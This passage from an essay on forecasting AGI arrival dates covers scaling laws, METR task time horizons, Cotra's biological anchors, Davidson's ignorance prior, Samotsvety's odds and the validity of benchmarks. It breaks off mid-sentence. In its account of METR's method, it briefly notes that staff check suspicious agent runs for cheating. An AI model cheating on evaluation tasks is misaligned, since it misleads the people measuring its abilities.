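But a scaling law only gives the loss for a certain amount of compute, so the forecaster still has to estimate when a company will use that much. It also doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at that loss, such as writing a correct proof or running a project. The floor is uncertain too. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's data in 2024, they got a floor of about 1.8, which leaves noticeably less room for improvement. And since late 2024, much of the progress has come from training after the pre-training stage, whose effects the pre-training loss doesn't measure.

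### How quickly compute and efficiency have grown

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better chips account for part of this growth, but most of it comes from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

Researchers have also found ways to get the same performance from less compute. In a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Forecasters often multiply the two trends to get growth in "effective compute", the amount that older methods would have needed for the same result. If compute grows fourfold each year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows about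 twelvefold.

With the exponent in the example above, a twelvefold increase shrinks the gap between a model's loss and the floor by just under a third. A forecaster can therefore use the scaling law to forecast the loss year by year, provided both growth rates continue. Limits on money, data or electricity could lower them.

The efficiency trend may be less smooth than its average suggests. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the innovations separately in 2025 and concluded that the switch to the transformer accounted for most of the gain, because its advantage grows as models get larger. If so, this part of AI progress has depended more on a few large advances than on many small ones. Patel and Han found that steady improvement of the data mattered more in pre-training than new network designs, which suggests a smoother trend.

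### How METR measures a time horizon

Lower loss doesn't tell an employer what work a model can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon to express AI capability in terms of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and a computer can check the result.
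2. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of the successful attempts, and for some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate instead.
3. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR's staff look through suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

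Take an invented model whose odds of success are 4 to 1 on a one-hour task and halve each time the task doubles in length:

| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has an 80% horizon of one hour and a 50% horizon of four hours.

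The hours in a four-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies among four-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

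The 50% horizon has grown very quickly since then:

| Model | When METR published the result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

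The figures in the middle of the table come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Some are very uncertain because METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the update's figure of a work week and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

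Estimated growth is slower when older data are included. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series from 2019, and about 131 days for models released since 2023. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found a similar shift, from 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, which remains untested.

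Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the reasoning models of early 2025, which may explain some of the faster growth in those years. It can't explain why growth has stayed fast since then, because the best models were already well past 30 minutes.

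### Extending the trend

If the doubling time stays constant, the time needed to reach a longer horizon is

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

The number of doublings needed to get from one task length to another is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. A work week is about 40 hours and a work month about 167, a little over four times as long, so going from a week to a month takes 2.1 doublings. At 3.6 months each, those would take about seven and a half months from METR's November 2026 update, which would put month-long tasks at July 2027. A work year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a week and needs 5.6 doublings.

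These sums treat the work week as a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter, and the table below assumes that it is a fifth as long, or 8 hours:

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% success | July 2027 | August 2027 | January 2028 |
| One year at 50% success | July 2028 | November 2028 | December 2029 |
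| One month at 80% success | March 2028 | June 2028 | April 2029 |
| One year at 80% success | April 2029 | September 2029 | March 2031 |

If the 80% horizon is really a tenth of the 50% horizon, one more doubling is needed, which adds four to seven months to the last two rows.

Mistakes in the starting point have little effect on the dates. Even if the present horizon were too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, correcting it would shift the dates by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. The doubling time matters much more. Using the average since 2019 instead of the latest figure moves the last date in the table by almost two years.

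So far, forecasts that assume the slower growth rate have been less accurate. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, noted that the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her own median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, and by November the best models were at about 40. Even the recent rate may be too slow for future forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

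Forecasters have used this arithmetic to revise their dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's date is earlier than any in the bottom row of the table because the group's model allows progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, rather than holding the doubling time constant.

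### Todd's four drivers

A sceptic can fairly ask why the lines on these charts should continue. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, tried to answer this in 2025 by looking at what had been producing them. He named four drivers of AI progress and argued that all four could continue until at least 2028:

- Companies were training larger base models. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, a model in 2028 could have 300,000 times as much as GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
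- Reinforcement learning was teaching models to reason. Developers set problems with checkable answers and strengthened the reasoning that led to correct ones. In 2023 GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a test of PhD-level science questions. A year later OpenAI's o1, which had this training, scored 70%, about as well as people with PhDs in the relevant field. Todd thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on this stage for its R1 model, which left room to spend a thousand times more.
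- Models were thinking for longer. Todd judged that GPT-4o could reason usefully for the equivalent of about a minute and o1 for about an hour, and he expected this to reach a month.
- Developers were building better agents, by giving models tools, memory and a way to check their own plans.

These drivers lengthen time horizons by making agents more reliable. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. A modest improvement in each step can therefore turn an agent that usually fails at a long task into one that usually succeeds.

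Todd disputed the objection that AI would stay poor at ill-defined work. He argued that longer tasks already demand more context and planning, and that models were getting better at them. People can also break many long projects into shorter pieces. He added that a new driver of progress had appeared every year or two, so another was likely before 2028.

On this argument, anyone who expects the trend to stop soon ought to say which driver will fail. But all four drivers use compute, so a collapse in investment would slow them together. Todd also had to extend benchmark trends to guess what the extra compute would achieve, and he based his claim about new drivers on only a handful of cases. He expected limits on money and electricity to take effect around 2030, so that either AGI would arrive by about then or progress would slow considerably. His rough projection for the end of 2026 was a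 time horizon of six hours, which the best models passed in February.

### Continuity and a target

People who make these forecasts concede that they assume the trend will continue, and their data can't establish that it will. METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no slowdown. It rejects an S-shaped curve because the early part of one looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where growth levels off. METR's chart therefore can't be used to predict a plateau.

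Trends in other technologies have broken without much warning. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then nearly stopped rising around 2005, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Farmer and Lafond found several breaks in their data, but not enough to make forecasting useless, and their error estimates include those breaks. However, they had removed 13 technologies that weren't clearly improving, including nuclear electricity. Anyone who extends an AI trend has made a similar selection, since AI attracts forecasters largely because it is progressing rapidly.

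The forecast also needs a target time horizon, though moderate changes to it have a fairly small effect. Kokotajlo cut his target from three years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated pace. A bigger problem arises if the tasks leave out an ability that AGI needs, because then even the longest time horizon might not be enough. In METR's November tests, AI models designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

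Tasks inside AI companies also seem harder than METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measures on its own work. That gap equals about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. A constant gap would postpone the forecast dates without changing the trend, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

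Some decisions require forecasting only a milestone that comes before AGI. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners who assume long timelines revisit that assumption once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own. If METR's recent trend continued, models would have a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks by the summer of 2027.

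## The case for wide probability distributions instead of dates

Some forecasters agree with the sceptics that nobody can predict the date AGI will arrive, but they still spread probabilities over many decades, using evidence to decide how much to assign to each. The philosopher Toby Ord argues for this approach in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and be able to take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038. His 80% range, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, runs from 3 to 100 years away.

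Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Most of these people also have wide ranges, and even Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. The right range could be wider than the spread of expert opinion, though, because experts who study the same charts may share the same mistakes.

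People who refuse to forecast AGI still make plans that depend on when it arrives. A health ministry that decides today how many radiologists to train will be paying some of them in the 2050s. If it trains the usual number, it is acting as if AI is unlikely to be reading the scans by then, even if the minister says nobody can know. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also think it may not erupt. Waiting for more certainty probably won't help, since Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the changes are already happening.

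### A starting point from ignorance

Suppose a forecaster knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and had failed every year. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked out in 2021 what someone in roughly this position should believe. If the chance of success in the first year of trying was 1/k, then after *n* years of failure the chance in the next year is

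1/(k + n)

The estimated chance of AGI arriving in a given year falls with each failed year, because each failure is slight evidence that the problem is hard. With k = 100, the chance was 1% in the first year and is about 0.6% after 70 years.

To get the chance over ten years, multiply the chances of failing in each year. These are (k + n − 1)/(k + n) for the first year, (k + n)/(k + n + 1) for the second, and so on. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (k + n − 1)/(k + n + 9) as the chance of ten failures in a row. The chance of at least one success is therefore

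10/(k + n + 9)

With n = 70, for the years from 1956 to 2026, this gives:

| k | Chance in the first year of trying | Chance in the next ten years | Years from now until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 369 |
| 100 | 1% | 5.6% | 169 |
| 10 | 10% | 11.2% | 79 |
| 2 | 50% | 12.3% | 71 |

The last row uses the rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events about which people know almost nothing. The rule is far too optimistic here, since it implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year. Yet it gives only 12% for the next decade. No choice of k can give more than 12.5%, because the chance in the first year can't be above 100%. Anyone who gives a higher figure must be using evidence other than the number of years without AGI.

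The prior also determines how strong that evidence must be to raise the probability of AGI within ten years to 50%. With k = 100, the odds against it are about 17 to 1, so the evidence must be about 17 times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. Two people can agree about every point on METR's chart and still reach different probabilities. Someone who thinks the growth of METR's time horizons is three times as likely if AGI is that close should end up at 15%, while someone who thinks it is thirty times as likely should end up at 64%.

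Counting years may be the wrong way to count attempts, since far more people work on AI now than in the 1960s. If the next ten years bring as much research as the last seventy, the same formula gives 29% for k = 100 and 16% for k = 300. But this calculation uses evidence about how fast research is growing, and the choice of k also draws on evidence. Davidson chose it partly by comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals, and he called the result a "semi-informative" prior.

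### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra had already tried to add evidence about computing power. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, used four main steps to estimate when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train an AI as capable as a person.

First, she estimated how much calculation the human brain does. Her central figure was 10^15 operations a second, and she assumed that an equally capable AI would need about ten times as many.

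Second, she estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, the anchors, and gave each a weight. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, lists the weights in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022):

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about as much calculation as a brain does while a child grows up | 5% |
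| Neural network, short horizon | The AI learns from tasks that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The tasks last up to several days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The tasks last weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | The network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes as much calculation as all animal brains did over evolutionary history | 10% |

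The weights add up to 90%, because Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors was right.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so a brain doing 10^15 operations a second has done about 10^24 by age 32. GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, a tenth as many. The other anchors are far higher. Her central estimate was about a trillion times GPT-3's training compute.

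Third, she projected how quickly developers would close the gap. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, and companies to spend more on training.

Fourth, Cotra calculated the probability that enough compute would be affordable in each future year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

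Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, concludes in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra's model was nearly right about spending and the price of compute but badly wrong about algorithms. She had them improving by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%, or threefold. Her main source was a study which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra lowered that rate because she thought progress would be harder on a broad ability than on one benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's.

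A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this mattered. The years needed to close a gap of twelve factors of ten are 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute):

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth expected in the model | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Growth measured by Epoch AI | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

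Cotra's own median was later than the top row because she expected spending to grow more slowly after an initial surge. Davidson published an updated version of her model in 2023, with a median of 2043, and a later recalculation with Epoch AI's figures moved the median to 2030. In 2022, Hobbhahn had already assumed faster algorithmic progress, though still not fast enough, and objected that the final distribution in Cotra's model was too narrow because it used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges.

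### The dispute over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected forecasting AGI from the brain's computing power in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He considered the brain's computing power just as uninformative, because the compute an AGI needs depends on how its designers build it, and they don't yet know how to build one.

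Yudkowsky's main precedent is a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Supercomputers passed his estimate for the brain, ten trillion operations a second, by 2002, but human-level AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late. He expected that if current methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would find a better method before then.

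Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the model, which was to give a rough latest date for AGI rather than pinpoint its arrival. Cotra had estimated when developers could afford to train AGI by brute-force trial and error, and Karnofsky agreed that they would almost certainly do it some other way. But he argued that a cheaper method would bring AGI sooner, and that if something other than compute held AI back, developers would have decades and strong incentives to fix it.

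Yudkowsky had anticipated the reply that the model gives an upper bound. He argued that no amount of extra compute might make up for not knowing how to build AGI, in which case the model isn't an upper bound either. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the report's early percentages. An upper bound of 2052 is compatible with AGI in 2027, but Cotra had given only a 10% chance of AGI by 2031, and an upper bound can't support a claim about early dates.

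Alexander thinks the model has held up fairly well apart from the growth rates. Progress since 2020 did come largely from compute, and removing the strangest anchors barely changes the result, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, compares this to trusting an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a 10% chance that the Second Coming ends the economy and a 10% chance that aliens multiply it. The extremes cancel there too, but an economist who takes them seriously gives people reason to doubt the 2.5% forecast. Averaging estimates reduces random error only if each estimate has some connection to the truth.

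When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only about three years. Cotra therefore didn't need accurate anchors to get a useful forecast, but for the same reason the anchors contributed less to it than the growth rates did. Yudkowsky was right that a comparison with the brain can't fix a date. His stronger claim, that the comparison carries no information, is harder to judge before anyone knows how much compute AGI takes.

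### Samotsvety and Erdil

Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record in forecasting competitions, relied less on a single model. In January 2023, eight of its members forecast when an AI would be able to pass a hard version of the Turing test. Judges would question the AI and real people and try their best to tell them apart. The people would have better general knowledge than 95% of the population and could consult experts.

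| | Average | Range among the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 31% | 20% to 40% |
| Chance by 2050 | 63% | 44% to 75% |
| Chance by 2100 | 81% | 67% to 93% |
| Year by which the chance is 10% | 2026 | 2025 to 2028 |
| Year by which the chance is 50% | 2041 | 2034 to 2060 |
| Year by which the chance is 90% | 2164 | 2075 to 2250, or never |

The year 2164 is the average for only six of the eight. The other two thought the chance of AGI would never reach 90%, because a catastrophe might come first, so the group's tail is longer than that figure suggests.

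A few months earlier, the group had given a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. Its members attributed the increase to thinking more about the question and using new AI systems. Some still gave substantial weight to Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors, but the group as a whole had come to rely more on imagining progress year by year, including the chance of a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

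More recently, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. In November 2026 he told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was over the software-only singularity. In this scenario, AIs find more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. This produces better AIs, which find further efficiencies, until ten years of progress have happened in perhaps six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a powerful loop is too weak to justify high confidence, and he gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

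The two parts of Erdil's forecast are consistent. If the loop has a 20% chance of running before 2029 and would bring full automation with it, a median of 2040 leaves 30 percentage points for the eleven years from 2029, when AI would mostly advance by slower routes. He doesn't expect AI to stall in the meantime, and predicts that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games.

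Erdil's forecasts have moved a good deal earlier. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at Epoch AI, thought AGI would take another three decades. Ord's essay for Forethought, published in March 2026, gives Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. The size of the change is uncertain because the milestones differ.

### Betting odds and measurement

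These probabilities are certainly personal, and a critic can object that they are betting odds presented as measurements. When a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, anyone can collect the days with that forecast and check whether it rained on about 30% of them. AGI will arrive at most once, so its forecasts have no similar record. Samotsvety's good record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within 12 months. Sarma and colleagues doubt that such skill carries over, because in one large tournament superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) and AI specialists still disagreed widely about AI risks after months of structured discussion.

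Some of the presentation does look like measurement. Samotsvety's table includes a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 45% for AGI by 2030. The interval describes only how much the eight forecasters differed from one another, but a reader could easily mistake it for the margin of error in a poll. If all eight had answered 31%, the interval would have had zero width, even though nobody would have known any more about AGI.

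Personal odds still have to obey some rules. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 but only 30% by 2040. That person should be willing to pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives by 2035, and to sell for $30 a ticket worth $100 if it arrives by 2040. The two trades leave them down $10. If AGI arrives between 2036 and 2040, they lose another $100, because they must pay out on the ticket they sold and the one they bought is worthless. Otherwise the tickets cancel out or both are worthless, and they lose only the $10. They lose money in every case, so at least one of their probabilities must be wrong.

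A consistent forecast isn't necessarily accurate, but it can change with evidence, and forecasters do revise their dates in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked a group of well-known forecasters and found that most of them moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025. Several, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, then moved to later dates during 2025. Everyone in the group who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These revisions also show that a single year's news can shift the odds a lot, so the difference between a forecast of 2038 and one of 2041 means very little.

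Rough odds can be good enough for a decision. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrived within five years. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 5%. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, and a government that believed 60% would make the same choice. The prior from ignorance with k = 100 gives 2.9%, so a government that relied on it alone would not spend the money. In this example, the decision depends on whether trends are useful evidence about when AGI will arrive.

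### Forecasts as planning scenarios

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, warns that when growth is exponential and its rate uncertain, the median "may not be very informative for decision-making". It estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If the true rate could be anywhere from fivefold to twentyfold, compute could grow between about 3,000-fold and 3.2 million-fold over five years. Dates are less sensitive to the rate, since a thousandfold increase would take 4.3 years at the slow rate and 2.3 at the fast one. The warning therefore applies more to forecasts of what AI will be able to do in 2031 than to forecasts of when it will reach a given level.

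Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have enormous consequences. A government could likewise prepare both for AGI in 2028 and for AGI in 2045. Planners would still need to consider probabilities, because they can't prepare for everything and have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to fund.

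They also recommend forecasts that depend on what the government does. A minister who knows that some event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a new policy would make it 10% or 30%. It would be more useful to forecast how tighter export controls on chips would change the date of AGI.

Sarma and colleagues see predictive value in compute trends, scaling laws and capital investment, the last because companies lose money if they are wrong. But the companies that invest most also tend to predict the earliest dates, and they may be spending for fear that a rival will get there first, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. Estimates based on the brain are much weaker evidence, because published figures for the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude. Prediction markets need a question that someone can settle, so they often use a narrow definition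 of AGI, which an AI can meet sooner than a broad one.

Plans also need triggers, which are observable events that would make a government reconsider its assumptions. Sarma and colleagues suggest setting one at the point where AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. The right evidence to watch depends on the policy. Security agencies should respond to what AI can do inside a laboratory, since a dangerous ability can matter before anyone sells it. Labour ministries can usually wait for effects on jobs and productivity.

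This trigger would be hard to apply. AI could write 90% of a company's code while people still made all the important decisions about research, and the share automated would depend on whether one counted hours, tasks or results. The companies have the best data, but Sarma and colleagues note that each may be reluctant to share it while its competitors don't. They also concede that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, governments would have to make most of these preparations much faster.

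Ord also argues that work that takes years to have an effect can still be worth starting. A book on AI policy needs about five years to have much effect, and on his odds there is roughly an 80% chance that it would come out in time. He used to think it was too late to write another one and now thinks he was wrong. A plan for 2035 also has to work in a different world, perhaps with other leading companies and with China making its own advanced chips. A LessWrong commenter on *Broad Timelines* accepts the wide distribution but still thinks most people should concentrate on early arrival.

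Some forecasters may reasonably decline to give any number. In the discussion of the LessWrong reply to Alexander, a market analyst describes being asked in 2015 to estimate the demand for carbon fibre in cars in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so the analyst explained this at the start of the report and drew a flowchart of possible outcomes and how the client could respond to each. The client therefore had a plan for more than one outcome, unlike the ministry that trains its usual number of radiologists.

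## Whether benchmark trends measure the distance to AGI

Many sceptics accept that AI benchmark scores and time horizons are rising steadily, but doubt that the rise shows how close AGI is. If someone learning French got ten more words right on each monthly vocabulary test, their teacher could use the trend to forecast next month's score, but not how soon the student could follow an argument between two Parisians.

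Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that many benchmarks compare new models with older ones rather than with people. Such a benchmark can compare models well and still be a poor measure of how far they are from human ability.

### Four reasons a score can mislead

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in Epoch AI's test with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at that difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated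 85%, so its near-perfect basic score did not mean it had almost nothing left to learn about the game.

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school problems. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems, though the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that evaluators either update with new questions every month or keep private. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a private test built from company code that isn't on the public internet. The best model solved 38.8% of its tasks. Contamination may explain little of the gap between this score and the higher scores on public tests, because the test had only ten tasks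 and they involved awkward company rules about things like billing and tax.

Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that a computer can grade. Developers can use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so models get the most practice at the kind of work that benchmarks measure. METR's November 2026 tests included some tasks that need judgement, and models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Progress was still exponential on tasks with checkable answers.

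The fourth problem is that a model's abilities are uneven. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. An average can hide how well a model performs at the skill a job depends on. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newer Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it matches experts at much computer work but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

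Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out. This is some evidence for a general ability that would also help with work outside the tests, but it is weaker than it looks if nearly all the tests use tasks that are easy to grade.

### Doubts about time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems. It compares AI with people, and it has no maximum score as long as METR can find longer tasks.

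Very long tasks are hard to find. In March 2026 Cotra wrote that METR had far fewer of them than short tasks, and had often estimated, rather than measured, how long people would need for the long ones. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Cost is one difficulty. Timing three professionals on one month-long task, at $100 an hour, would cost about $50,000, so a set of 50 would cost about $2.5 million.

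Poor data on people can also make AI look worse than it is. METR counts only people's successful attempts, so a task that half of them fail looks easier than it is. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

Another doubt is that METR's benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work. In 2025 METR gave an agent 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but researchers who read a sample of it found nothing they could merge without changes. The code often lacked the proper tests or documentation that a project's maintainers would have required.

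Forecasters can allow for this by adding time. In 2025 ryan_greenblatt guessed that it would take about two years to get from 80% success on month-long benchmark tasks to full automation of research engineering. At the current pace of METR's trend, AI would reach that success rate around March 2028, so his guess would put full automation in early 2030. He expected a shorter gap if AI progressed faster than he thought likely.

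The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose a model has even odds of completing a task that takes a person 40 hours, and its odds halve whenever the task length doubles. Its 50% horizon is 40 hours, but its 99% horizon is only 40/99 hours, or about 24 minutes, because a 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 40 hours about two years after the 50% horizon did.

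Which of the two matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A programmer can throw away a bad draft, but a bank can't easily recall money it has sent to the wrong account. METR also can't measure a 99% horizon reliably, because a single faulty task among 50 would keep even a perfect model below 99%.

There is no agreed horizon that an AI would need to reach to be an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues call this a huge weakness of their original method. They added two other methods, one of which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They think it is easier to say what speedup an Automated Coder would provide than what horizon it would have. All the methods gave fairly similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging.

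### titotal and the AI 2027 curve

Forecasters who agree on the data can disagree about which curve to draw through it. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* gave a 45% weight to a curve that rises faster than an exponential. The computational physicist titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) that neither the data nor the reasoning supported this choice.

The model forecast when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. On the disputed curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on, and even infinitely many of them take only

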